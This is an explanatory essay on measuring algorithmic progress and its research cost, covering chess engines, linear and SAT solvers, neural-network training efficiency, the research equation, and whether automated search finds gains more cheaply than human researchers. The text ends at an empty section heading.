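# What algorithmic progress has cost, and whether automated search can find it more cheaply than human researchers

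## Units of algorithmic progress and the costs of finding it

Algorithmic progress is a reduction in the computation a program needs to reach a given level of performance on the same hardware. Examples include a new version of a chess engine that plays as well as the old one in half the time, and a training procedure that brings a neural network to the same accuracy with fewer arithmetic operations. Computer scientists have measured such gains for decades, but the working hours, test runs and money spent finding them are harder to establish. This now matters in practice because language models can search for improvements on their own, and a laboratory has to decide whether to spend its next dollar on them or on people.

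Google DeepMind's announcement *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a 1% reduction in the training time of Gemini, Google's family of language models. The reduction came from a system in which language models rewrite programs. The system found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones, which made that routine 23% faster. Google DeepMind wrote that, for work of this type, days of automated experiments had replaced weeks of expert effort. It did not give the cost in money.

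People have found gains of similar size on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy in the shortest time on eight graphics processors. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked two contributors how long their improvements had taken. One change cut training time by 0.7% and took about 25 hours, some 20 of them spent exploring, mostly on ideas that failed. Another cut it by 1.3% and took about 5 hours, because the idea came from an existing paper and needed one new line of code. The first change therefore took roughly 36 hours per 1% and the second took 4, excluding the time spent on the work behind the paper.

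These cases don't show whether the machine or the people were cheaper. Days of computing can't be compared directly with hours of work, Gemini is far larger than the speedrun's model, and one of the three changes relied on research that someone else had paid for.

### Efficiency at a fixed level of performance

The basic unit of algorithmic progress is the efficiency factor, which is the computation the old algorithm used divided by the computation the new one uses for the same result. A factor of 2 means half the computation, or one doubling of efficiency. OpenAI applied this measure to image recognition. AlexNet, a network from 2012, took 3.1 teraflop/s-days to train, where one teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second for a day. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 reached the same accuracy with 0.069 teraflop/s-days, a factor of about 44, or five and a half doublings.

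Economists write efficiency as *A*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines *A* as the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability. In the paper's example, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to match the accuracy of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700, so *A* rose 700-fold.

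This definition leaves out some progress. The first system to do a task has no earlier system to compare it with, and OpenAI notes that a breakthrough may make an infeasible task merely expensive without producing a measurable efficiency gain. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also separates efficiency improvements from capability improvements, though a developer can turn the first into the second by using the saved computation for a larger model.

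Contestants in the speedrun compete on time, which is a good proxy for computation when the savings come from doing less arithmetic. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* compared the two on the speedrun and found that cuts in arithmetic operations closely tracked cuts in running time, though the gap was wider in a parallel contest with a larger model. AlphaEvolve's change to Gemini is probably an exception, because a better way of dividing up a matrix multiplication can save time by keeping the chip busier, even if the number of operations barely changes. Running time on fixed hardware therefore captures gains that a count of operations would miss, but it doesn't separate mathematical improvements from engineering ones.

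### Running cost, price and research cost

The cost of running an algorithm is the cost of the chips and electricity used for one execution, such as one training run or one answer from a finished model. Algorithmic progress lowers this cost. Training and use need separate efficiency measurements because a change that shortens training may not make the finished model cheaper to run.

Eth and Davidson point out that the price users pay for a fixed capability can fall for reasons other than better algorithms, such as cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Even a developer's own training bill depends on the hardware, how fully the chips are used and the cloud infrastructure, so a falling bill is weak evidence of algorithmic progress.

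Research cost is what a developer spends to find a better algorithm. It is spent once, but the saving recurs on every later run, so whether a 1% saving is worth finding depends on how much is spent on those runs. Suppose a change that saves 1% costs $10,000 to find. It pays for itself on a single $1 million training run and returns a hundred times its cost on a $100 million run. The speedrun's training runs last under two minutes, so a contributor who spends 25 hours shortening them by 0.7% will never recover the time. That work is worth doing only for what it teaches or for the pleasure of the contest.

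OpenAI's factor of 44 covers only the final training run of each network. The failed runs before it count as research cost, and a method can shift compute between the two. An architecture search, which automatically tries many network designs, may use a lot of compute to find a network that takes little to train. Other improvements widen the range of settings under which a network trains well, which saves trial runs but may not shorten the final one.

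### What goes into research cost

Cunningham and colleagues divide research effort into human researchers, experiment compute and the computation that AI models use when they do research. The corresponding costs are labour, experiment compute and model usage. Labour cost is hours multiplied by a wage. Experiment compute is the computation used to test ideas, including those that fail. Model usage is the cost of running the AI agent, a language model that plans, writes code and runs experiments over many steps on its own.

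The parts of the research cost need separate accounts because one may not be able to replace another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily labour and research compute substitute for each other, and the result depends on the model. They are strong substitutes in the baseline model, but substitution is close to zero in a model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. In that case, extra labour is of little use without more compute to test ideas. If the second model is right, an agent that costs almost nothing would still leave most of the research cost in place wherever experiments account for most of it.

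In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models a research budget as machine input times its price plus labour times the wage. In his model, a task goes to a machine if the machine's output per dollar is at least as high as a person's. Speed matters only through its effect on output per dollar. Suppose an engineer who costs $150 an hour answers three small design questions an hour, or $50 per question. An agent that costs $20 an hour and answers one question every two hours costs $40 per question, so it gets the task despite being six times slower. If the agent also uses $15 more experiment compute per question than the engineer, the engineer is cheaper.

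Automated search is any procedure that proposes, tests and keeps changes to algorithms without a person choosing each one. In AlphaEvolve, for instance, language models write candidate programs, automatic evaluators run and score them, and an evolutionary algorithm picks which stored programs to use in the next round of prompts.

Average cost is total spending divided by total gain, and marginal cost is the cost of the next gain. The two can differ widely, for people and machines alike. A team that finds ten cuts of 1% at 4 hours each and then needs 60 hours for an eleventh has an average cost of about 9 hours per 1% and a marginal cost of 60 hours. The team needs the marginal cost to decide whether to continue. METR uses marginal cost for this reason, under the name "local returns", and its expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve equal improvement,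 starts from the current algorithm. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, make the related point that the next researcher hired may be less productive than the average one, in which case doubling the wage bill buys less than double the research.

The borrowed speedrun record also shows the difficulty of accounting for upstream research, the earlier published work that an improvement draws on. Cost estimates usually omit this work, and how much of it to count is a matter of judgement. Erdil and colleagues observe that for chess engines, it is equally defensible to count only the people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who does research on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count grows much faster because it starts from a lower base, which makes the same progress look far more expensive. With AI models, there is the added problem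 that they are trained on much of the published literature, which may include the very improvements that an experimenter asks them to find. Such contamination makes an agent look cheaper than it would be on a problem with no published answer.

### Why percentages compound

Small improvements come as percentages of a quantity that keeps shrinking, and they do not add up. Cut a training run of 100 minutes by 1% and 99 minutes remain. The next 1% removes 0.99 of a minute. After *n* cuts the run lasts 100 × 0.99ⁿ minutes: 60.5 minutes after fifty cuts and 36.6 after a hundred. The run has halved when 0.99ⁿ = 0.5, and

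n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69.

If each successive 1% cut in running time takes the same amount of work, halving the running time takes about 69 times as much work as a single 1% cut. At ten hours per cut, that is 690 hours, or roughly four months of full-time work for one person.

Adding percentage reductions in training time gives nearly the same result as compounding them over short stretches. METR adds the gains from six speedrun records to get 9.8%, while compounding them gives 9.4%. Addition doesn't work over long stretches because the sum can exceed 100%. The speedrun's training time fell from about 45 minutes to under 2, a drop of about 96%. It would take more than 300 successive cuts of 1% to produce that drop, and adding those cuts would give a total of more than 300%.

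"Faster" can also refer to either higher speed or shorter running time. The two percentages are nearly equal for small changes, since a program that runs at 1.01 times its old speed takes 0.99% less time, but they differ more for AlphaEvolve's routine. If its speed rose by 23%, its running time fell by about 19%, and if its running time fell by 23%, its speed rose by 30%. On either reading, the routine must have taken up only around 5% of Gemini's training time, because the improvement shortened the total by just 1%. Even eliminating the routine would have saved no more than that 5%. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit within a single routine, where code that already runs at half of the attainable efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two. The cost per 1% gained from one component is therefore weak evidence of what halving the whole would cost.

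### The research equation

Multiplying by 69 assumes that the last 1% on the way to a halving costs no more than the first. Economists who study whether ideas get harder to find use an equation that goes back to the growth theorist Charles Jones in 1995. In its simple form, which METR also uses, it reads

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

where *A* is efficiency, *R* is research effort per unit of time, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. With β at zero, A^(−β) equals 1 and growth depends on effort alone. With β above zero, the same effort buys slower growth the further the algorithm has already come.

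The cost of a doubling follows in a few steps. The growth rate is (dA/dt)/A, so the equation rearranges to R dt = A^(β−1) dA, where the left side is the effort spent in a short interval. Summing from *A* to 2*A* gives the effort for one doubling:

A^β × (2^β − 1)/β.

For the next doubling, from 2*A* to 4*A*, only the term A^β changes, and it becomes 2^β times as large. Each doubling of efficiency thus costs 2^β times the last. (At β = 0 the sum is ln 2 wherever one starts, so the cost never changes.)

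Most published work reports another number, the returns to research, *r*, which is how many doublings of efficiency follow from one doubling of cumulative research effort. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* explains that the effort is cumulative because today's algorithm builds on all the earlier work, so a laboratory that doubles its staff does not immediately double its technology. Once efficiency, A, is far above its starting level, cumulative effort grows in proportion to A^β. Efficiency then grows as cumulative effort to the power 1/β, so *r* = 1/β.

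Three values show how much hangs on this parameter. The table sets the cost of the first doubling at 1.

| | β = 0 | r = 1 (β = 1) | r = 1.4 (β ≈ 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, relative to the last | 1 | 2 | 1.64 |
| Second doubling | 1 | 2 | 1.64 |
| Fifth doubling | 1 | 16 | 7.2 |
| Tenth doubling | 1 | 512 | 86 |
| All ten together | 10 | 1,023 | 219 |

Ten doublings make a factor of about 1,000, a little more than the 700-fold gain at GPT-2's level. At β = 0, every doubling takes the same effort and *r* has no finite value. At *r* = 1, each doubling after the first few takes about as much effort as all the earlier ones combined. At *r* = 1.4, each doubling still takes more effort than the last, but all ten together take about a fifth of the effort they take at *r* = 1. A modest error in *r* therefore produces a large error in any long-range estimate of effort.

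The conversion from 1% to a halving also changes when β is above zero, because each 1% cut costs slightly more than the one before. By the end of a halving, the cost per 1% has risen by a factor of 2^β. A halving then costs about 89 times as much as the first 1% cut at *r* = 1.4, and about 99 times as much at *r* = 1. The figure of 69 is therefore a lower bound unless progress is getting easier.

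Even when *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes more research effort than the last. At *r* = 1.4 it takes 64% more, and the effort would fall only if β were negative. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, explains that progress would accelerate at an *r* above 1 if AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of the systems' efficiency would then double the research effort available per month. At *r* = 1, the next doubling would need twice the effort and take as long as the last. At *r* = 1.4, it would need only 1.64 times the effort, so each doubling would take 18% less time than the one before. Epoch AI adds that this argument treats thinking as the only input to research. Experiments may still need as much computation as before, which would weaken the case for acceleration. Estimates of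 *r* for software fall on both sides of 1.

The simple equation also assumes that doubling the effort in a given month doubles that month's progress. Erdil and colleagues use a more general form, θ × A^(−β) × I^λ, in which *I* is research input, θ is a constant that sets the scale, and λ describes how well people work in parallel. A λ below 1 means that researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The returns to research become *r* = λ/β, and *r* alone no longer determines what a doubling costs. If λ and β are both 0.5, *r* is 1, but for a team of constant size each doubling would be only 1.41 times as costly as the last. To keep the time between doublings constant, a laboratory would still have to double its team each time.

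Using either form requires combining labour, experiments and model usage into a single measure of effort. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. If labour is a third of the budget and grows by 20% a year, and experiment compute is the other two-thirds and grows by 80%, research effort grows by about 60% a year. Counting only researchers would put that growth at 20%, which would make the estimate of *r* three times as high for the same record of progress.

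Algorithms do not always improve along a smooth curve like the one described above. The efficiency of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. A cost per doubling fitted across such a jump averages one very productive year with many ordinary ones.

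## Old chess programs and solvers tested on equal hardware

A chess program from 1995 loses to a current one partly because its algorithm is worse and partly because it ran on a slower computer. Running the old and new software on both old and new machines separates the two causes. The ratio of the old program's times on the two machines is the hardware factor. The ratio of the two programs' times on one machine is the software factor, which is an efficiency factor as long as both programs reach the same result.

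Suppose the old program takes 1,000 seconds on the old machine and 50 on the new one, and the new program takes 5 seconds on the new machine. Hardware then accounts for a factor of 20 and software for a factor of 10, or 200 together. The software factor is the same on both machines only if the new program takes 100 seconds on the old one. If it takes 400, because its developers wrote it for a machine with more memory and several processor cores, the software factor on the old machine is 2.5.

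### Chess engines

The Elo system rates chess players by their results against one another, and only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. To convert a rating gain into an efficiency factor, one has to know how much extra computation would have produced the same gain.

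Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and that faster hardware could explain about half of the gain. She generally subtracted the likely effect of hardware from the total, and she described the hardware estimates for chess as very noisy. Much of her evidence came from rating lists. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, for example, plays programs against one another on standard hardware, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. But that hardware has become faster over time, from 4 MHz for the top program of 1984 to 3.6 GHz for the top program of 2020. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats, with "low confidence", Grace's conclusion that algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware across all six of her fields.

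Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated how well Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess engine that predates Stockfish's use of neural networks, would play on older computers. He capped the number of positions it could examine, had it play 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and a series of older engines, and matched each cap to the processors of a given year. He estimated that on a 486 processor from 1994, Stockfish 8 would have a rating of 2,850, the level of world champion Garry Kasparov. To beat Kasparov in 1997, IBM had needed Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke estimated that better algorithms had reduced the computation needed by two to three orders of magnitude.

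A year later, Hippke revised the date in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using measured Stockfish speeds on old processors instead of a general speed rating. By the new estimate, Stockfish could play at Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware. The PC engines actually in use reached that level only around 2006, about ten years later. The date still depends on how much time the engine has for each move. In one of Hippke's benchmarks, Stockfish 8 examines 6,200 positions a second on a 1995 Pentium. At three minutes a move, a common tournament pace, it would examine 1.1 million positions, enough for about 3,200 points on his scale. Stockfish might therefore reach Kasparov's level on even older machines, if they had enough memory.

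The second test also gives the engine's rating at each level of computation.

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 17,500,000 | 3,302 |
| 1,090,000 | 3,205 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 17,100 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

A sixteenfold cut in computation lowers playing strength by 97 points at the top of the table, while a fourfold cut lowers it by 536 points at the bottom. An algorithmic improvement worth 100 points is therefore equivalent to about 16 times as much computation on a fast machine, but only about 1.3 times as much on a very slow one. Each step is uncertain by tens of points because a match has 100 games, but that uncertainty is too small to explain the difference.

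Some of this flattening may be inherent in chess, and some of it comes from tuning. Stockfish's developers need thousands of games to test each change, so they use games of about 30 seconds, while the main competitions allow between 3 and 90 minutes. On current computers, an engine searches millions of positions per move in either case, and Hippke believed that nobody optimises engines to search fewer. A current engine on a 1994 processor therefore runs outside the range its developers tuned it for, so the test probably understates how well they could have made it play on that processor.

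Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered a prize in 2021 for an experiment that would measure this effect. His post, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposes two matches. In the first, the old engine plays on its original hardware, and the experimenter looks for the least computation the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine plays on modern hardware, and the experimenter looks for how much computation the old engine needs to win. The first match measures improvement at the task the old engine was built for, while the second also includes the new engine's adaptation to bigger computers.

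Christiano concluded from further runs by Hippke that modern algorithms, with twenty years of software progress behind them, would have won the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner, Fritz, used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000. By this measure software had contributed less than hardware, even though investment in software had grown much faster. Christiano thought software had contributed more at the playing strength of 2015, because the old engines basically cannot reach that level with more computation.

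Hippke had earlier guessed that software accounted for about 70% of the Elo gain over 25 years. He compared the 700 points that Stockfish gained in eight years on constant hardware with 375 points from a 400-fold increase in computing power. The 375 figure looks too low, because at the 70 points per doubling he assumed, a 400-fold increase is worth about 600 points. Using 600 lowers the software share to 54%, close to Grace's estimate of half. One commenter added that matches between versions of the same engine exaggerate the gain from software.

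Christiano also wanted to exclude opening books and endgame tables if producing them had required large computers, because crediting them to programmers would overstate the returns to human research. For a similar reason, he chose Stockfish 8 over later versions, whose neural networks take a lot of computation to train.

### Linear and mixed-integer programming

Linear programming means choosing quantities, such as how much of each product a factory makes, so that a total such as profit is as high as possible within certain limits. The total and the amounts being limited are weighted sums of the quantities. In a mixed-integer problem, some quantities must be whole numbers, as when a company decides whether to open a warehouse (1 for yes, 0 for no). A solver, the program that finds the answer, may then have to search a great many combinations.

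*Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the US President's council of science advisers (PCAST), contains perhaps the best-known figure for algorithmic progress. According to the mathematician Martin Grötschel, whom it cites, a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

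The multiplication is right, but the 82 years is an estimate, presumably projected from a shorter run on a newer machine. Dividing 82 years by the hardware factor of 1,000 gives 30 days, which is a feasible run for 1988 software on a machine from 2003. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) describes a test that fits. In November 2002, the 1988 version of CPLEX, a commercial solver, was run on a Pentium 4 with a production-planning model that had 401,640 constraints. This is probably the model behind Grötschel's figure.

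A more serious problem is that the figure describes one model, which people noticed because it had improved so much. Sherry and Thompson quote the claim in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* and object that a case study of linear solvers is a poor basis for conclusions about algorithms in general. A single model is a poor basis even for conclusions about linear solvers. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, list nine mixed-integer problems on which the combined gain from hardware and software ranges from 33 to 43,725, so the reported gain depends heavily on which problem a writer picks after seeing the results. Large models also tend to gain more. In an earlier test of linear solvers that Koch and colleagues review, the average gain from 1997 to 2001 was 2.3 over 677 models, but more than 20 for those with over 500,000 rows.

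Robert Bixby, who worked on both CPLEX and its later rival Gurobi, measured the gain over whole sets of models. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012), Bixby reported that from 1988 to 2004, better software made solving linear problems 3,300 times faster and better hardware made it 1,600 times faster. The software gain was about twice the hardware gain, compared with 43 times in Grötschel's example. Bixby added that the standard linear algorithms had barely improved since 2004.

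For mixed-integer problems, Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, dating from 1991 to 2007, on 1,892 real-world models, using identical machines and a limit of 30,000 seconds (a little over eight hours) per run. He compared each version with the next, using only models that at least one of the two could solve, and multiplied the average speedups together to get a combined speedup of more than 29,000 times. OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes speed doubling every 13 months for 21 years in a similar series that continues with Gurobi.

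Comparing the first and last of these CPLEX versions directly gives a much smaller number. Koch and colleagues cite such a comparison by Andrea Lodi, with the same time limit and almost the same number of models, in which the 2007 version was 68 times as fast as the 1991 version. The old version solved only 15% of the models in time and the new one 67%. The comparison counts the old version as finishing at the limit whenever it ran out of time, so 68 is too low. The chained method meets the limit less often at each step, but it multiplies gains from a different selection of models each time, so it is possible that no single model became 29,000 times faster to solve. Other papers cite the larger kind of number more often. A statistics paper, *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), cites a software factor of 780,000 for 1991 to 2015 and multiplies it by a hardware factor of 570,000 to reach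 450 billion.

Koch and colleagues treated unsolved problems separately. They took the best result from three solvers of around 2001 and the best from five recent ones, all run on the same desktop processor. On problems that both groups could solve within 24 hours, the average software factor was about 9 for linear problems and about 50 for mixed-integer ones. These averages are a form of geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very large gains. The main mixed-integer benchmark has 240 problems. None of the old solvers could solve 149 of them within 24 hours, while the new solvers took 104 seconds on average to solve those 149. If unsolved problems are counted as finishing at the time limit, the software factor on this benchmark is 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. If they are counted as taking 100 times the 24-hour limit, it is 8,125.

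To measure the speedup from hardware alone, Koch and colleagues needed code that had not changed. They used a CPLEX routine that took the same number of steps in the 2000 and 2019 versions. On 16 problems, it took an average of 1,146 seconds on an 870 MHz Pentium III and 56 seconds on the newer processor, a speedup of about 20 times. When the newer processor's other cores were also busy, the average rose to 121 seconds and the speedup fell to about 9 times.

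In total, linear solving became about 180 times faster and mixed-integer solving about 1,000 times faster. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the speedup of mixed-integer solvers since the early 2000s, including hardware gains, at three to six orders of magnitude. The average from Koch and colleagues is at the bottom of that range.

The table sets these results side by side. The last column is the average time in which software alone doubled the speed of solving.

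| Test | Period | Software factor | Hardware factor | Time per software doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Grötschel's one model | 1988–2003 | 43,000 | 1,000 | 12 months |
| Linear, Bixby | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1,600 | 16 months |
| Linear, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 9 | 20 | about 6 years |
| Mixed-integer, Bixby, chained | 1991–2007 | 29,000 | not given | 13 months |
| Mixed-integer, Lodi, direct | 1991–2007 | 68 | not given | 2.6 years |
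| Mixed-integer, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 50 | 20 | 3.5 years |

The factors of 9 and 50 are the most careful of these estimates, but they leave out the problems that only new solvers can handle, where Koch and colleagues see the greatest progress. Other biases make progress look larger than it was. Developers have tuned recent solvers on the benchmark problems, and the new solvers could use eight processor cores, while most of the old code could use only one. Any time saved by spreading work over several cores counts as software progress in this test, although a Pentium III has only one core and would not have run the solvers any faster this way.

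Separating software gains from hardware gains is even harder for newer linear solvers, because they run on graphics processors, which none of the leading solvers used in 2020. In the tests for *cuPDLP-C* (2023), the new solver ran on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and its conventional rivals ran on a desktop processor. These tests show which package is faster, but not how much of the difference is due to software. Comparing one graphics-processor solver with its successor is more informative. *cuPDLPx* (2025) reports a speed-up of about 3 to 4 times over the earlier cuPDLP at moderate accuracy, and 6.8 times when another routine simplifies the problem first. Linear programming seems to be improving quickly again, at least for users who can accept an approximate answer.

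### Satisfiability and the wider survey

A satisfiability (SAT) solver searches for true-or-false values of variables that make a logical formula true. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old and new solvers on 200 problems with a limit of 900 seconds each. Three solvers from 1996 to 2003 solved between 71 and 93 problems on a computer from 2019, while three solvers from 2016 to 2019 solved between 77 and 106 on a computer from 1999. On this set, twenty years of software progress therefore improved results at least as much as twenty years of hardware progress. The set excluded the largest recent problems because the old computer could not handle them.

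Their results also depend on the machine, as the chess results did. Grasp, the oldest solver, solved 73 problems on the 1999 computer and 76 on the 2019 one. Siege, from 2003, solved 37 on the older computer and 93 on the newer one. Tests on the older computer alone would have suggested that SAT solvers got worse between 1996 and 2003.

Chess, linear programming and SAT all have long records and active competitions, and researchers may have chosen to study them because they improved. Grace found some sign of this selection bias within SAT, where solvers in regular competitions improved by 5% to 15% a year, while surveys with problems chosen afterwards showed much faster progress.

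Sherry and Thompson tried to avoid the bias by collecting 128 algorithm families from 57 textbooks. Each family is a set of methods for one problem, such as sorting. They traced the improvements through 1,137 research papers and looked at how the number of steps in the worst case grows with the size of the input, *n*, without running any programs. If the old method takes *n*² steps and the new one takes *n* log *n*, the gain is about 100-fold at *n* = 1,000 and about 50,000-fold at *n* = 1 million.

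Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, even for large inputs. Another 13% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because someone had replaced an exponential-time method with one whose running time grows far more slowly as inputs get larger.

| Input size | Median improvement per year | Share of families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
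| 1 thousand | 6% | 17% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 45% |

These figures come from a conference draft. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts the share of algorithm families that kept pace with hardware at 30% to 43% for inputs of 1 million. On either figure, most families lagged behind hardware at that size, so the solver results, which come from fast-moving fields, are a poor guide to a typical algorithm.

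Sherry and Thompson would record no improvement for a mixed-integer solver that becomes 50 times faster through better heuristics, because it still takes exponentially many steps in the worst case. They also left out approximate methods, which many users prefer for hard problems. Some of the families without progress may have reached a mathematical limit, and others may have received little research.

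They also found that improvements had become rarer. In the 1970s, researchers improved 30% of the families then known, and the share fell in later decades. One explanation they consider is that the easier discoveries have already been made. Koch and colleagues report a similar trend in practice, with each new idea helping a smaller subset of problems.

Neither observation shows that improvements have become more expensive, because these tests measure gains but not research costs. Grace points out that even when a chess program has a single author, outsiders don't know how many hours went into it or how many of its ideas came from other people. The largest jump in Bixby's series, a tenfold gain in 1998, came when the developers of CPLEX set out to implement about thirty years of published theory that commercial solvers had almost entirely ignored. The cost of that jump depends heavily on whether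 one counts the earlier research.

The slowdown in linear programming is just as hard to interpret. Between the tests by Bixby and those by Koch and colleagues, the time it took for better software to double solving speed rose from about 16 months to about six years. If the same number of people worked on linear solvers throughout, each doubling took more than four times as much work. But if most of them moved to mixed-integer problems, where the gains were larger, the work per doubling might not have risen.

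## Measured savings in neural network training compute

Comparing neural networks takes more work than comparing solvers. A solver from 2001 still runs today, so anyone can time it against a new one, but researchers have to train a network before they can test it. Some retrain old and new networks to the same accuracy and count the operations each one needs. Others estimate the savings statistically from published results. A third method is to remove innovations from a modern network and measure how much more computation it then needs.

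### Retraining networks to a fixed accuracy

Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI found their 44-fold saving by retraining open-source versions of 15 popular image-recognition networks, with few changes to the settings. They looked for the least computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the images.

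| Network | Date | Training compute (teraflop/s-days) | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 3.1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 0.71 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.28 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.15 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.12 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 0.069 | 44 |

On average, the computation needed halved every 16 months. Other tasks showed faster savings over shorter periods. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, beat a three-year-old English-to-French translation system with 61 times less compute. A year after the Go program AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero matched it with 8 times less compute. Both later systems are famous successes, so these comparisons probably overstate the typical rate. The savings also depend on which earlier system is used for comparison. A larger Transformer used only 9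 times less compute than GNMT, a more recent translation system.

OpenAI reports a tenfold saving in training compute at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, with efficiency doubling every 17 months. But the compute figures it lists, 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days, differ by a factor of 23, so the rate at that accuracy is less certain.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that the rates this method gives can differ by about a factor of ten, depending on the target accuracy. An old network can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so a new network saves little. At a hard target, the old network may need far more compute, and almost all of the improvement then looks algorithmic. Stockfish showed the same pattern, since 100 rating points were equivalent to far more computation at high playing strength than at low. AlexNet's accuracy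 was an easy target by 2019, so the factor of 44 probably understates the saving at the accuracies developers then wanted.

### Estimating savings from published results

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted an equation to the published accuracy of about a hundred image-recognition networks, so they did not have to choose a target. The equation predicts accuracy from training compute, the number of training images and the year of publication. They left out re-implementations, which can benefit from newer software libraries, and networks found by automated architecture search.

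In their equation, compute and time contribute to accuracy through the sum

0.154 × ln(compute) + 0.159 × (years since 2012).

One year of algorithmic progress therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. At that rate, efficiency doubles every eight months, close to the nine months Epoch AI reports. The 95% confidence interval is 4 to 25 months, which Epoch AI notes includes OpenAI's estimate of 16 months. Epoch AI attributes about 45% of the improvement in image recognition to better algorithms, 45% to more compute and 10% to more data.

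*Algorithmic progress in language models* applies a similar method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It measures how well each model predicts the next word in Wikipedia articles or in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The starting point is an equation for a model's loss, or prediction error:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants (*A* is not efficiency here). The paper represents progress by letting the effective values of *N* and *D* grow by a fixed percentage each year, as if a later model had more parameters and more text than it really has. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the two growth rates add together. If better algorithms halved both the parameters and the text needed every 16 months, they would halve the compute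 needed every 8 months.

The paper's central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, not the later training that turns it into an assistant.

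Later work has made this result much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* keeps a central estimate of about 3× a year, but its interval, based on updated data, runs from 1.5× to 64×. It also describes a bias, identified by Parker Whitfill, that more data of the same kind would not remove. The equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in a given year. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also train the largest models, the equation will attribute some of the algorithms' contribution to compute, and the estimated rate will be too low. If they train smaller models, the estimate will be too high. Epoch AI writes that growth might be up to nine times slower than originally estimated.

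The preferred equation also assumes that an innovation saves the same factor on a small training run as on a large one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* compares about 90 versions of the equation, including three that relax this assumption. Those three predicted held-out results almost as well as the preferred version did, so the published data could not show whether the savings factor changes with the size of the run.

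### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used experiments instead. They ran ablations on a small Transformer, swapping one modern component at a time for its older counterpart and measuring how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. They tested five kinds of component, including the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) and the way the network keeps track of word order.

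Most of the innovations reduced training compute by less than a factor of 2, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate factors gives the modern Transformer a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced from 2017 onwards, but the measured advantage with all the changes in place was 7.9-fold. Multiplying gains from separate papers will therefore tend to overstate the total.

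Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from the literature for three improvements they hadn't tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, about 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. Multiplying these by the gain they had measured gives about 76. The regression on published models implies a 22,000-fold gain over roughly the same years, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

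### How savings depend on scale

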